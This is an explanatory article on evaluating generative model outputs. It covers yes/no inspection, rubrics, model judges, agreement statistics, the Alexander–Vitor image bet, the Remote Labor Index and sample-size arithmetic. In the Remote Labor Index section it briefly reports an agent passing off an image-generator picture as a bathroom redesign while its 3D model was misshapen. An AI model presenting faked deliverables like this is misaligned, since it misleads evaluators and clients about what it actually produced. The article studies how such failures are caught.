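# Yes/no checks, rubrics and automated grading of generative model outputs

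## What are the ways to grade what a generative model produces?

A generative model is a program that produces new material, such as text, images or software code, in response to a written instruction (the prompt). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best-known kind. People who build or use these models have to judge the output, for example to choose between two models or to decide whether a document can go to a client. A person can give the output a yes or no, mark it against a written list of requirements, or compare it with another output and pick the better one, but increasingly another program does the judging.

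Many older machine-learning systems take much less judgement to grade than generative models. A spam filter gives one of two answers, and once people have labelled the test emails, anyone who counts the filter's correct answers gets the same total. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka contrasts this with open-ended generation, where one prompt has many correct responses that differ in wording, order and detail. An exact-match test, which compares the output with a stored answer character by character, rejects "The capital is Madison" when the stored answer is "Madison". Some prompts have a checkable result (a number, a multiple-choice letter, code that either runs or doesn't), but most requests for prose do not.

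Meeting summaries are a good example of the harder kind. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a summarizer built for Airbnb's support staff and concludes that a customer conversation has no single "gold" summary. Giving the grader a reference answer, a known good answer to compare against, only partly solves the problem. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (Sood, Gardiner and Condell, 2026) tested six models on meeting minutes, scoring them by textual similarity to human-written minutes. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, came last. It added formatting that the human minutes lacked, and on one collection of meetings it had the best coverage of the reference text but the worst precision. Experts can also disagree about which facts are worth recording. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical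 Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts decided which borderline facts from meetings counted as key, and their agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

### One summary, graded four ways

Take an invented project meeting. The team moves a product launch from 3 March to 17 March. Priya agrees to get a new packaging quote by Friday, and Tom agrees to warn the retailers about the new date. Somebody proposes raising the marketing budget by 12%, and the team leaves that for next week. A model reads the transcript and writes:

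> The team moved the launch to 17 March. Priya will get a new packaging quote by Friday. The team approved a 12% increase in the marketing budget.

The summary leaves out Tom's task, and it reports a budget approval that never happened.

The simplest way to grade a generative model's output is yes/no inspection, in which a person answers one question about one output with yes or no, such as "Is this summary acceptable?" This can be very quick. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 people as they sorted chatbot replies into categories for helpfulness and harmlessness, and each judgement took a little under a minute on average. Talking through the reasons afterwards took about another five minutes.

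For a meeting summary, those timings leave out the time it takes to learn what was said in the meeting. In *What's Wrong?*, Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024) assembled 200 machine-written summaries averaging 117 words, of meetings whose transcripts averaged about 9,070. At 240 words a minute, the summary takes half a minute to read and the transcript takes 38 minutes. Someone who reads only the summary will probably say yes because nothing in it looks wrong, while someone who sat through the meeting would question the budget sentence.

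A checklist asks for more. A criterion is one stated requirement that an output meets or fails. A rubric is a written set of criteria, for one task or a kind of task, with a rule for combining them into a grade, and a checklist is a rubric whose criteria are all yes/no questions. Wu and colleagues gave their graders questions of this sort, and five in the same spirit would produce these answers:

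1. Does the summary give the main decision? Yes.
2. Does it give every follow-up step? No, Tom's is missing.
3. Are the names, dates and numbers right? Yes.
4. Did the meeting really make every decision that the summary reports? No, the budget is still open.
5. Is the summary concise? Yes.

*AutoChecklist* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of grading, scores a checklist as the share of yes answers, with optional weights for the questions that matter more. Unweighted, the summary gets three out of five. Whether a false budget approval should fail the whole summary depends on the rule for combining answers. The two noes are more useful here than the score because they show an editor what to fix.

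A grader can answer only the question about concision from the summary alone. Kirstein and colleagues found a similar split among their nine error types. Graders can spot repetition, incoherence and bad language without the transcript, but need it for the other six, which include omissions and invented content. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers took a median of 4.73 minutes to score each model-written legal document against expert rubrics.

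In a pairwise comparison the judge sees two outputs and says which is better. Suppose a second model writes:

> The launch moves to 17 March. Priya will get a packaging quote by Friday, and Tom will tell the retailers. The budget proposal waits until next week.

Any careful reader prefers the second summary, but the comparison returns only that choice, without a reason. As Raschka points out, it also doesn't show whether the winner is good enough to use. If both summaries had contained the false approval, one of them would still have won.

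Comparison has a reputation for speed, and the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* needed a median of only 1.92 minutes per comparison. Yang and colleagues caution that some of the time saved may come from shortcuts, such as favouring the longer document. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant saving for image captions, which took about 10 seconds to rate directly, but reports that comparing artworks took 10 seconds and rating them took 27. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) spent 419 seconds choosing the better of two long answers to a deliberately difficult question, and only 36 seconds more when they also marked individual passages. Expert comparisons of professional work in *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks, took over an hour each. Most of the time seems to go into reading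 and understanding the material, so the form of the question matters less when the material is long.

The last option is a model judge, a language model (or a model that also handles images) that grades another model's output. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists the judge's inputs as the item, the criteria, the type of evaluation and, optionally, a reference answer. The judge returns a verdict and can add an explanation or suggestions for improvement. In one prompt, Wu and colleagues asked their judge for a yes or no, a reason of at most 50 words and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Their judge worked about 15 times as fast as human annotators applying the same criteria. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) roughly estimates that grading a thousand outputs costs $10–50 and takes hours with a model judge, compared with $1,000 or more and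 days with people.

A model judge could answer the five questions about the launch meeting in seconds. But it might miss the budget error, because the transcript does include a budget, a 12% increase and people speaking in its favour. Sood and colleagues thought this kind of mistake common enough to warn their human annotators not to treat a proposal as a decision.

### The form of a verdict and its source

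"Checklist" describes the form of a verdict, while "model judge" describes who or what gives it. People often run these two choices together, as when they treat rubrics as something for machines and yes/no answers as something for people. Nearly every combination is possible, and all of these could apply to the launch meeting:

| Form of verdict | Person | Program with fixed rules | Model judge |
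|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | A colleague says whether the summary is usable | A script checks that it has fewer than 100 words | The model says whether the transcript supports one sentence |
| Scale | An expert gives 7 out of 10 for completeness | A script computes similarity to a reference summary | The model gives 4 out of 5 for clarity |
| Set of criteria | A colleague answers the five questions | A script checks length, headings and date format | The model answers the five questions |
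| Comparison | A reader picks the better of two summaries | A script picks the one closer to the reference | The model picks the better of two |

An "automated grader" is any program that issues the verdict without a person, so the term covers both columns on the right. Examples include software tests, object detectors for images, proof checkers for mathematics and model judges. Researchers can keep the form the same and change the source, as Yang and colleagues did when they had GPT-5.4 repeat the lawyers' rubric scoring and comparisons on the same tasks.

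*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) borrows names for three types of rubric from education research. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric breaks quality down into minimal yes/no propositions. The five questions above are close to atomic, though the one about "every follow-up step" could still be split into one question for Priya and one for Tom.

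Human graders also vary in expertise. A layperson can say whether a summary reads well, but grading a summary of clinical research requires someone who knows the field, and it takes a lot of time. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the specialists spent more than 120 hours on 200 summaries, an average of at least 36 minutes each. They scored every summary from 0 to 10 on several qualities and annotated 1,800 concepts. "Human evaluation" can mean this or a glance of less than a minute, so the term is not very informative without details of how the grading was done.

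### Wrong verdicts, and graders who share them

A grader can accept a bad output (a false pass) or reject a good one (a false fail). Sood and colleagues asked two people and a model judge to label the same 741 facts about meeting minutes by answering a binary question about each, such as "does the transcript support this fact?". The judge accepted 84 facts that both people rejected, and rejected only 9 that both accepted. These mistakes were overwhelmingly false passes, so the judge's scores overstated the quality of the summaries.

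Errors of both kinds feed into the pass rate, the share of inspected outputs that receive a yes. Suppose 80 of 100 summaries are good. A grader who wrongly rejects 4 of the good ones and wrongly accepts 10 of the bad ones will report a pass rate of 86%. (A small sample adds uncertainty of its own.)

Two older ideas from the social sciences help to sort these errors. Reliability is the extent to which repeated gradings, or different graders, give the same result. Validity is the extent to which the grades measure the quality that somebody wanted to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues tie each to a type of error: random error damages reliability, and systematic error damages validity. Two graders of the launch summary could end up in any of four situations:

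| | Graders check what matters | Graders respond to something else |
|---|---|---|
| **They agree** | Both check the transcript and reject the summary | Both skip the transcript, like the clear prose and accept the summary |
| **They disagree** | Both check the transcript, but one overlooks the budget error | Neither checks; one likes the style and the other finds it curt |

Two graders who don't read the transcript can agree on every summary and still miss every invented decision in them, and their agreement would not reveal the problem.

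Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a judge that is consistent but misses real changes to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They tested seven model judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, using pairs of texts that differed by a small edit. Some edits changed only the style and should not have affected the verdict. Others changed the substance, for instance by extending a claim about one river basin to all basins, and human annotators confirmed the direction of the change. With the judges set to a comparable level of stability, their verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the stylistic edits but changed after only 31.9% of the substantive ones, so they would have scored well on a test of consistency alone. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) reports a milder form of this problem with generated marketing-style content. Its model judge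 gave fairly consistent scores on repeated runs but did not always agree with human reviewers about which changes were improvements.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement, the percentage of items on which two graders give the same verdict, can be high by chance when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two graders each say yes to 95% of outputs at random, they will still agree about 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 for the shared yeses plus 0.05 × 0.05 for the shared noes). High agreement can therefore hide errors on the rarer verdict. In Wu and colleagues' study, human annotators matched an expert auditor in 96.5% of cases when judging whether summaries captured the support agent's promises, but they found only a third of the few cases to which the auditor gave the rarer verdict.

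Cohen's kappa, the usual remedy for two graders who sort items into categories, is the agreement they achieve beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains "chance" as each grader tossing a coin, which may be weighted to match that grader's habits. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, the automated grader passed about 69.1% of criteria and the human raters about 69.9%, so coins weighted to those rates would agree 57.6% of the time. The reported kappa was 0.911, which corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 96%. Sood and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 91–92% of facts, with lower kappas, between 0.79 and 0.84.

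Krippendorff's alpha applies the same kind of correction to any number of graders, and it works with missing verdicts and with scales as well as categories. Kirstein and colleagues' annotators averaged 0.78 on it. The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores, and estimates how much of their variation comes from real differences between the outputs rather than from differences between graders and noise. If one grader always scores two points below another, a "consistency" version of it ignores the gap and an "absolute agreement" version counts it. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, therefore recommend computing both and treating a difference between them as a sign of bias.

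These numbers all measure how much graders agree. They are evidence of validity only if one of the graders is already trustworthy, and Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that researchers have always checked this. Their example is SummEval, a collection of human-graded summaries that many studies use to show that model judges match people. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries side by side. Later studies had models grade summaries one at a time or in pairs, and used scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. At least one study gave its judge no definition of fluency.

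## When is a person's yes or no enough?

Suppose a bakery asks an image model for a poster of a cake with seven candles, and someone in the shop counts the candles and says yes or no. A rubric or a model judge would add very little, because the candles are visible and the person can count to seven and see the whole picture at once. Everyone in the shop also agrees on what a candle is, and if the model often draws six or eight, they will find out quickly. A yes is less trustworthy when any of these conditions is missing.

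A person's yes or no is enough only if the property being judged is visible in the output. Nobody can tell by looking at the picture of the cake whether the model copied another bakery's photograph. Similarly, a reader can catch the false budget approval in the summary of the product-launch meeting only by comparing it with the transcript.

The person giving the yes or no has to know what a correct output looks like. Most adults can judge a cake, but a diagram of a heart valve can look beautiful and still have the anatomy wrong. Someone who never studied anatomy will judge how well it is drawn, not whether it is accurate. Giving them a correct diagram to compare against makes up for some of the missing knowledge.

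The inspector also needs to examine the whole output, because a yes covers only the parts they looked at. This is easy with a picture but harder with a spreadsheet, which has formulas behind its numbers, or with a long video, where the first error may appear forty minutes in.

People should decide what counts as a yes before they see the output. Otherwise, a shop that asked for a poster of a cake with seven candles, and needs it by noon, may well accept six candles and a burnt stub.

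A person's yes or no is enough to judge a model only if failures are common enough to see. Suppose a bakery uses an image model to make a picture of a cake for a poster. If one cake in a hundred has the wrong number of candles, someone who looks at twenty will probably see no mistakes, and people also overlook rare mistakes more easily. This hardly matters for the poster, because the bakery needs only one good picture.

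### Five pictures for a hundred dollars

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter, Vitor, $100 about what image models would be able to draw three years later. He recounts the bet in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, which tended to draw the right objects in the wrong arrangement. If the prompt described an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the model might put the lipstick on the astronaut. The missing skill is called compositionality, the ability to combine parts as the prompt describes. Vitor thought it would take an actual internal model of the world, while Alexander expected a slightly better language model to fix most of the errors.

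They agreed on five scenes:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

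On 1 June 2025, the best model available would get ten attempts at each of five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". If the two bettors disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

People argued about the verdicts in this case, even though it looks ideal for yes/no inspection. Anyone knows roughly what a llama looks like, the image fits on a screen, and the models of 2022 failed constantly. The two sides had even written down the standard three years in advance.

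| Images from | Model | Prompts passed | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 of 5, or 1 of 5 | Alexander, or Surge AI's evaluators |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI's evaluators |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

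In September 2022, Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Imagen did not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. His readers objected. Edwin Chen of Surge AI, which supplies human evaluators to AI developers, asked his own team to judge the images, and they accepted only the cat. They found no bell on any llama's tail and no robot that was recognizably a farmer, and most of the basketballs weren't red. Alexander then withdrew his claim and waited.

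### What counts as a bell?

For the January 2024 round, Surge had five evaluators judge ten DALL-E 3 images per prompt. The key caused the least disagreement, because it is easy to agree about an object that is completely absent. The evaluators found no key in the raven's mouth or anywhere else on the bird.

A yes or no is harder to give when an object is doubtful. In Imagen's best llama picture, the possible bell looked more like a globe. With the basketball, the difficulty was telling red from orange. Surge passed two of the ten DALL-E 3 farmer pictures but said that even their basketballs could have been more obviously red. In 2025, Gwern accepted the ball in the GPT-4o picture as red because the whole image had a yellow tint, and people normally allow for the colour of the light when they judge an object's colour. A stricter judge might have rejected the picture, but Alexander would still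 have won with the other four.

Alexander's strictness varied within a single post. He failed DALL-E 2's farmer because it stood in front of the cathedral rather than inside it, but he passed Imagen's robot farmer partly because it wore a little hat. His reason was that the switch to robots had made the prompt harder. But nobody had agreed beforehand on what a robot farmer should look like, so Alexander, who had $100 at stake, had to decide after seeing the picture.

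"In every particular" requires every detail to be right, but it leaves open how red a red ball has to be. A usable threshold might be that the ball's colour is closer to the red patch than to the orange patch on a given colour chart. For the bell, it might be that somebody who hasn't read the prompt calls the object a bell.

Surge tried something close to this with the two DALL-E 3 images that came nearest to showing an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. It asked people who write image descriptions for a living what they saw. In one image they described a fox floating near the astronaut, so he wasn't holding it. In the other he was holding it, but they took the red thing at its mouth for a tongue or a cherry. This is a clever way to keep the prompt from influencing the inspector, but it is weak evidence on small details, because a person can leave out something that is plainly there.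 Only one of the two descriptions that Surge printed for the floating fox mentions red lipstick.

The wording of the prompts was also ambiguous. The top hat could belong to the man in the factory or to the cat, and Surge's evaluators had to judge that the cat was more likely. Forecasters on prediction markets had put a 62% chance on Chen granting Alexander the win for 2023, so they were predicting how strict he would be as well as how much image models would improve. Some were furious when he passed only two prompts.

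### Do five passes show mastery?

By June 2025 there was little left to dispute, because GPT-4o produced all five scenes on the first try and matched the requested styles much better than earlier models had. Alexander took this as support for his view that pattern-matching and real understanding differ in degree. People had told him that AI only matched patterns and would never reach real understanding. He thinks that models move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and that people call it understanding when the patterns are as deep as those humans can match.

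In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that image models had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in the training data, and a developer can create extra training examples to fix a known weakness. Five prompts are also a very small sample. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a new scene, a row of five characters that included a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and the model failed four times in a row. In one attempt the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

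Marcus is right about what the verdicts can support. A yes on the llama picture shows that the picture is right. One good image in ten was enough to pass a prompt, so even a fairly weak model had a chance, and DALL-E 3 passed the farmer prompt despite failing eight times out of ten. His suspicion that OpenAI trained on these prompts is plausible, but he offers no direct evidence for it. He also reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, so the improvement went beyond the five famous scenes.

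Alexander and Marcus agree on more of the facts than the titles of their posts suggest. Alexander tried a harder prompt, with a fox in lipstick that held a basketball, read a newspaper with a given headline and had on its shoulder a raven with a key. GPT-4o couldn't get it quite right. He compares this to a person who hears a long instruction once and tries to keep it all in mind, and he expects models to overcome this when they can plan a picture and check it part by part. Marcus sees a limitation inherent in language models. A yes or no about a picture can't settle whether the limitation is inherent. Neither of them had said how many new scenes a model must get right to count as having mastered the skill, just as no threshold had been stated for "red". A claim about the model should at least be based on enough new prompts.

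### One general question or several specific ones

The llama example was troublesome partly because one verdict had to cover a child, a llama, a desert, a bell, the bell's position and the picture's style. Two studies from 2023 suggest that people agree more when each question covers a single detail. Both used image models that are now very old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

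In *TIFA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) broke prompts into small questions with fixed answer choices. For "a photo of three dogs", two of the questions are whether there are three dogs and how many dogs there are. Two people answered each of 1,029 such questions about 126 images, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.88. Hu and colleagues also had people rate 800 images from 1 to 5 on a general question, "Does the image match the text?", and agreement on those ratings was 0.67.

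The comparison is imperfect because a five-point scale gives annotators more ways to differ than a yes or no, and the two groups of images were not the same size. Still, the instructions for the general question suggest why it was harder. Annotators had to work out how many elements of the prompt were missing or wrong, treat objects as more important than attributes, and count a missing object's attributes as missing too. This meant answering the small questions in their heads and then combining the answers by judgement.

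*DreamSync* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2023) reports a small trial of a way to train image models. Three of the researchers compared pairs of images, one from the original model and one from the retrained version, and chose which better matched the prompt or said that they couldn't tell. All three gave the same answer on only 42.5% of 200 prompts, compared with the roughly 11% expected if they had answered at random. For most prompts they couldn't tell which image was better, and the two models scored almost the same, 50.08 to 49.92.

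The team then asked outside raters roughly eight detailed questions per image, which they could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". Three raters answered each set, for 1,060 prompts and 8,183 questions in all, and their agreement was 0.684. This time the retrained model's images scored higher, earning 74.3% of the available points against 70.9% for the original's, with half a point for each "unsure".

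Sun and colleagues sensibly conclude that researchers should ask detailed questions, but the two trials differed in more than wording. The first asked for a comparison, while the second asked about one image at a time, used different raters and was much larger. The 42.5% is also a share of unanimous answers, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the 0.684. The "unsure" option is still worth copying. One of their examples asks whether a man in a plain shirt is dressed like an engineer, which is very similar to the case of the robot farmer in his little hat.

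### A yes or no on professional work

A single yes or no can suit complex work as well as simple pictures. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), for example, tests whether AI agents can do freelance work. It uses 240 projects that professionals had completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. An agent receives the brief and the files and has to produce the same kind of deliverable.

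The evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. They choose among three grades (worse than the professional's and not acceptable, as good, or better), and the two upper grades count as a pass. Three people judge each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate".

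The work is complex, but the design meets most of the conditions for a simple check. The evaluators are trained workers and subject experts, and they have a professional's version for comparison. They can open dozens of file types on a purpose-built platform. The standard is the same every time, and the reference to a reasonable client discourages evaluators from grading by personal taste. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects whose success becomes visible only later, such as search-engine optimization. In early tests, they tried detailed rubrics for each project but found that a deliverable could satisfy the listed points and still fall short of professional standards.

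When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Many of the failures were obvious. In their written reasons, evaluators cited poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. Failures included videos that ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes, which a person can reject without a rubric. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to reach a verdict.

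The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this mainly shows that they agreed about the failures. It is poor evidence that they could agree on the few good deliverables. Nearly everything failed, and two people who each said yes to a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree 95.1% of the time. Individual evaluators probably said yes a little more often than the majority did, which would lower the chance figure somewhat. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every deliverable that the evaluators had passed. This was a useful precaution because six false passes would have doubled the best score, and it took little work because there were so few passes.

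Comparing two agents' deliverables was harder than giving a verdict on one. Each comparison took 17.4 minutes on average, and evaluators who could choose either deliverable or a tie agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. They chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so most disagreements were about whether either deliverable was better. Judging two pieces of work both unacceptable is often easier than deciding which is closer to being acceptable.

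The agents have since improved a great deal. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November 2026 leaderboard with 41.3%, followed by a model at 21.3%.

Better work takes more effort to inspect. One project in the July round asked for a floor plan and photorealistic views of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking view, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model of the room was untextured and misshapen. An evaluator who looked only at the picture could easily have passed it. The Center for AI Safety points out that an evaluator has to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry to catch the fake.

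Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as deliverables became more complex, and they suggested using more experienced evaluators and longer inspections. A new agreement figure for the strongest models would be useful. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard page of the company that helped to create the test, still gave 94.4% in July 2026. At a pass rate of 41.3%, chance agreement is only about 52%, so a new measurement of 94.4% would be strong evidence that evaluators can tell good work from bad. But even at the original pace, collecting three verdicts on each of 240 projects would take about 137 hours per model.

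## How many outputs must be inspected, and what does pass or fail leave out?

Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index comes from 240 freelance projects. Another 240 projects of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different score. The likely size of the difference depends on the pass rate and on how many outputs people inspect.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random draw from a huge pool of possible prompts. The pass rate on the test is then an estimate of the pass rate on the whole pool. Its standard error, the typical size of the mistake in that estimate, is

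SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed pass rate and n is the number of outputs. Suppose a person passes 90 outputs out of 100. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the pass rate is 90%, give or take about 6 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many inspections. Claude Fable 5.2's margin is also about 6 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for its 20-point lead over the next model.

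The formula treats every output as independent evidence. Ten images for one prompt provide less evidence than one image for each of ten prompts, because a model that fails on a prompt once will probably fail on it again. When Miller accounted for the grouping of questions by passage in DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. Published margins of error may well be too narrow in general. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Messing in which the standard errors from typical evaluations were 40 to 60% too small.

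### Twenty passes out of twenty

If 20 outputs out of 20 pass, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it also misleads in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 outputs, intervals meant to contain the true pass rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. For tests with fewer than a few hundred outputs, they recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which common statistical software can compute. After 20 passes in 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. It can also extend further on one side of the measured rate than the other, which is appropriate near 0% or 100%. For Manus's 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, for example, it runs from 1.2% to 5.3%.

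Surgeons have a quicker rule for a record with no failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who reported no complications in n operations that the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. If the failure rate is f, the chance of n clean results is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−fn) when f is small and falls to 5% when fn is about 3. So 100 outputs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate near 3%. Someone who wants to be 95% confident that fewer than one output in a thousand is bad has to inspect about 3,000 and find no failures.

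### Why good models are expensive to compare

A comparison takes more outputs than a single measurement, because both pass rates are uncertain. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none. For yes/no verdicts on separate sets of prompts, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

n = 7.85 × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / (pA − pB)²

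Here n is the number of outputs per model, pA and pB are the two pass rates, and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and error rate.

| True pass rates | Outputs per model, separate prompts | Outputs per model, same prompts (best case) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 | 31 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 | 150 |
| 95% and 97% | 1,500 | 385 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,300 | 780 |
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 | 385 |

As the last row shows, when models are tested on separate prompts, detecting a two-point gap takes fewer outputs if pass rates are near 100% than if they are near 50%, because pass rates near 100% fluctuate less. Comparing good models takes many outputs because the gaps between them are small. If 95% of one model's outputs pass, no other model can beat it by more than five points.

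This is why a small test can work well early on and then stop working. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks because early changes to a system have large effects. With 50 tasks per version and pass rates around the middle, the formula gives 80% power to detect a gap of about 28 points, which an early fix might well achieve. Telling a 95% pass rate from a 97% one means inspecting 3,000 outputs in all. At the 11.4 minutes that the Remote Labor Index's evaluators needed per deliverable, judging each output once would take 570 hours.

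Testers can inspect fewer outputs if they give both models the same prompts, so that neither gets easier ones by chance. Only the prompts that one model passes and the other fails then help to show which is better. The right-hand column of the table assumes that the weaker model fails every prompt that the stronger one fails, plus a few more. With pass rates of 95% and 97% on 385 prompts, the stronger model would pass about eight that the weaker one fails.

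Real models don't overlap so neatly. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions. As a rule of thumb, pairing roughly halved the variance, which would cut the 1,500 prompts to about 750. Wang also found that much of the remaining noise came from models answering the same question differently on each attempt, and that averaging over several answers removes a lot of it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models near 50% must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by only 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the savings may differ for essays or pictures. Averaging also multiplies the number of outputs to grade, which is much easier for a test suite to handle than for a person.

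### Saturation as a statistical problem

People call a test saturated when nearly all outputs pass and it no longer separates the models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a measurement. They take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a test, divide it by the standard error of that gap, and compute

saturation index = exp(−(gap / SE)²)

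The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are just as hard to separate but score well below the ceiling. They counted 29 of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks as saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often than newer ones.

The count depends on an unusual choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who treat a benchmark of n questions as if it had only √n to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. If the best model scores 97% on a benchmark of 1,500 questions and the fifth-best scores 95%, counting all 1,500 questions gives an index of about 0.0004, which they would label "very low" saturation. Counting only √1,500, or about 39 questions, gives 0.82, which they would label "high". They report that changing the discount leaves the benchmarks in roughly the same order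 but moves more than three quarters of them into a different category, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the figure of nearly half. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used the same discount when it found the top five agents on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, to be statistically indistinguishable.

Anthropic recommends keeping saturated tests to catch regressions, because a fall from nearly 100% is a sign that something has broken.

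### What ten attempts change

Testers can also raise a pass rate by allowing several attempts. Scott Alexander's bet, for instance, required one correct image out of ten for at least three of the five prompts. Suppose a model gets any given image right 10% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. All ten images fail with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, so the model satisfies a prompt 65% of the time. The chance that it satisfies three, four or five of the prompts is

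10 × 0.651³ × 0.349² + 5 × 0.651⁴ × 0.349 + 0.651⁵ ≈ 0.77

With only one image per prompt, the same model would reach three out of five less than 1% of the time.

The 77% assumes that all five prompts are equally hard. A model that gets a quarter of its images right on two prompts and none on the other three also averages 10%, but can never satisfy more than two prompts.

Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. A 20-sided die lands on a chosen number 5% of the time, but the chance that it does so at least once in 100 rolls is 99.4%. Brooker points out that people who use AI agents aren't that forgiving of failure, and prefers to measure the chance that all k attempts succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets three out of three attempts right only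 42% of the time.

The right measure depends on what happens to the failures. Best-of-ten suits the bakery, which needs only one good poster. It is a poor measure for refunds, because a customer whose refund goes wrong gets no benefit from the nine that went through.

Brooker accepts the forgiving measure where tasks are simple and the grader is reliable. Even a small error rate matters. If an inspector wrongly accepts 2% of bad images, a model that never draws the scene correctly will still get at least one of its ten images accepted 18% of the time.

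### What a threshold discards

A yes/no verdict doesn't distinguish a barely acceptable output from a superb one, or a near miss from a disaster. Anthropic's example is a support agent that identifies the customer's problem and verifies their identity but fails to process the refund. This is better than failing immediately, but both count as a no.

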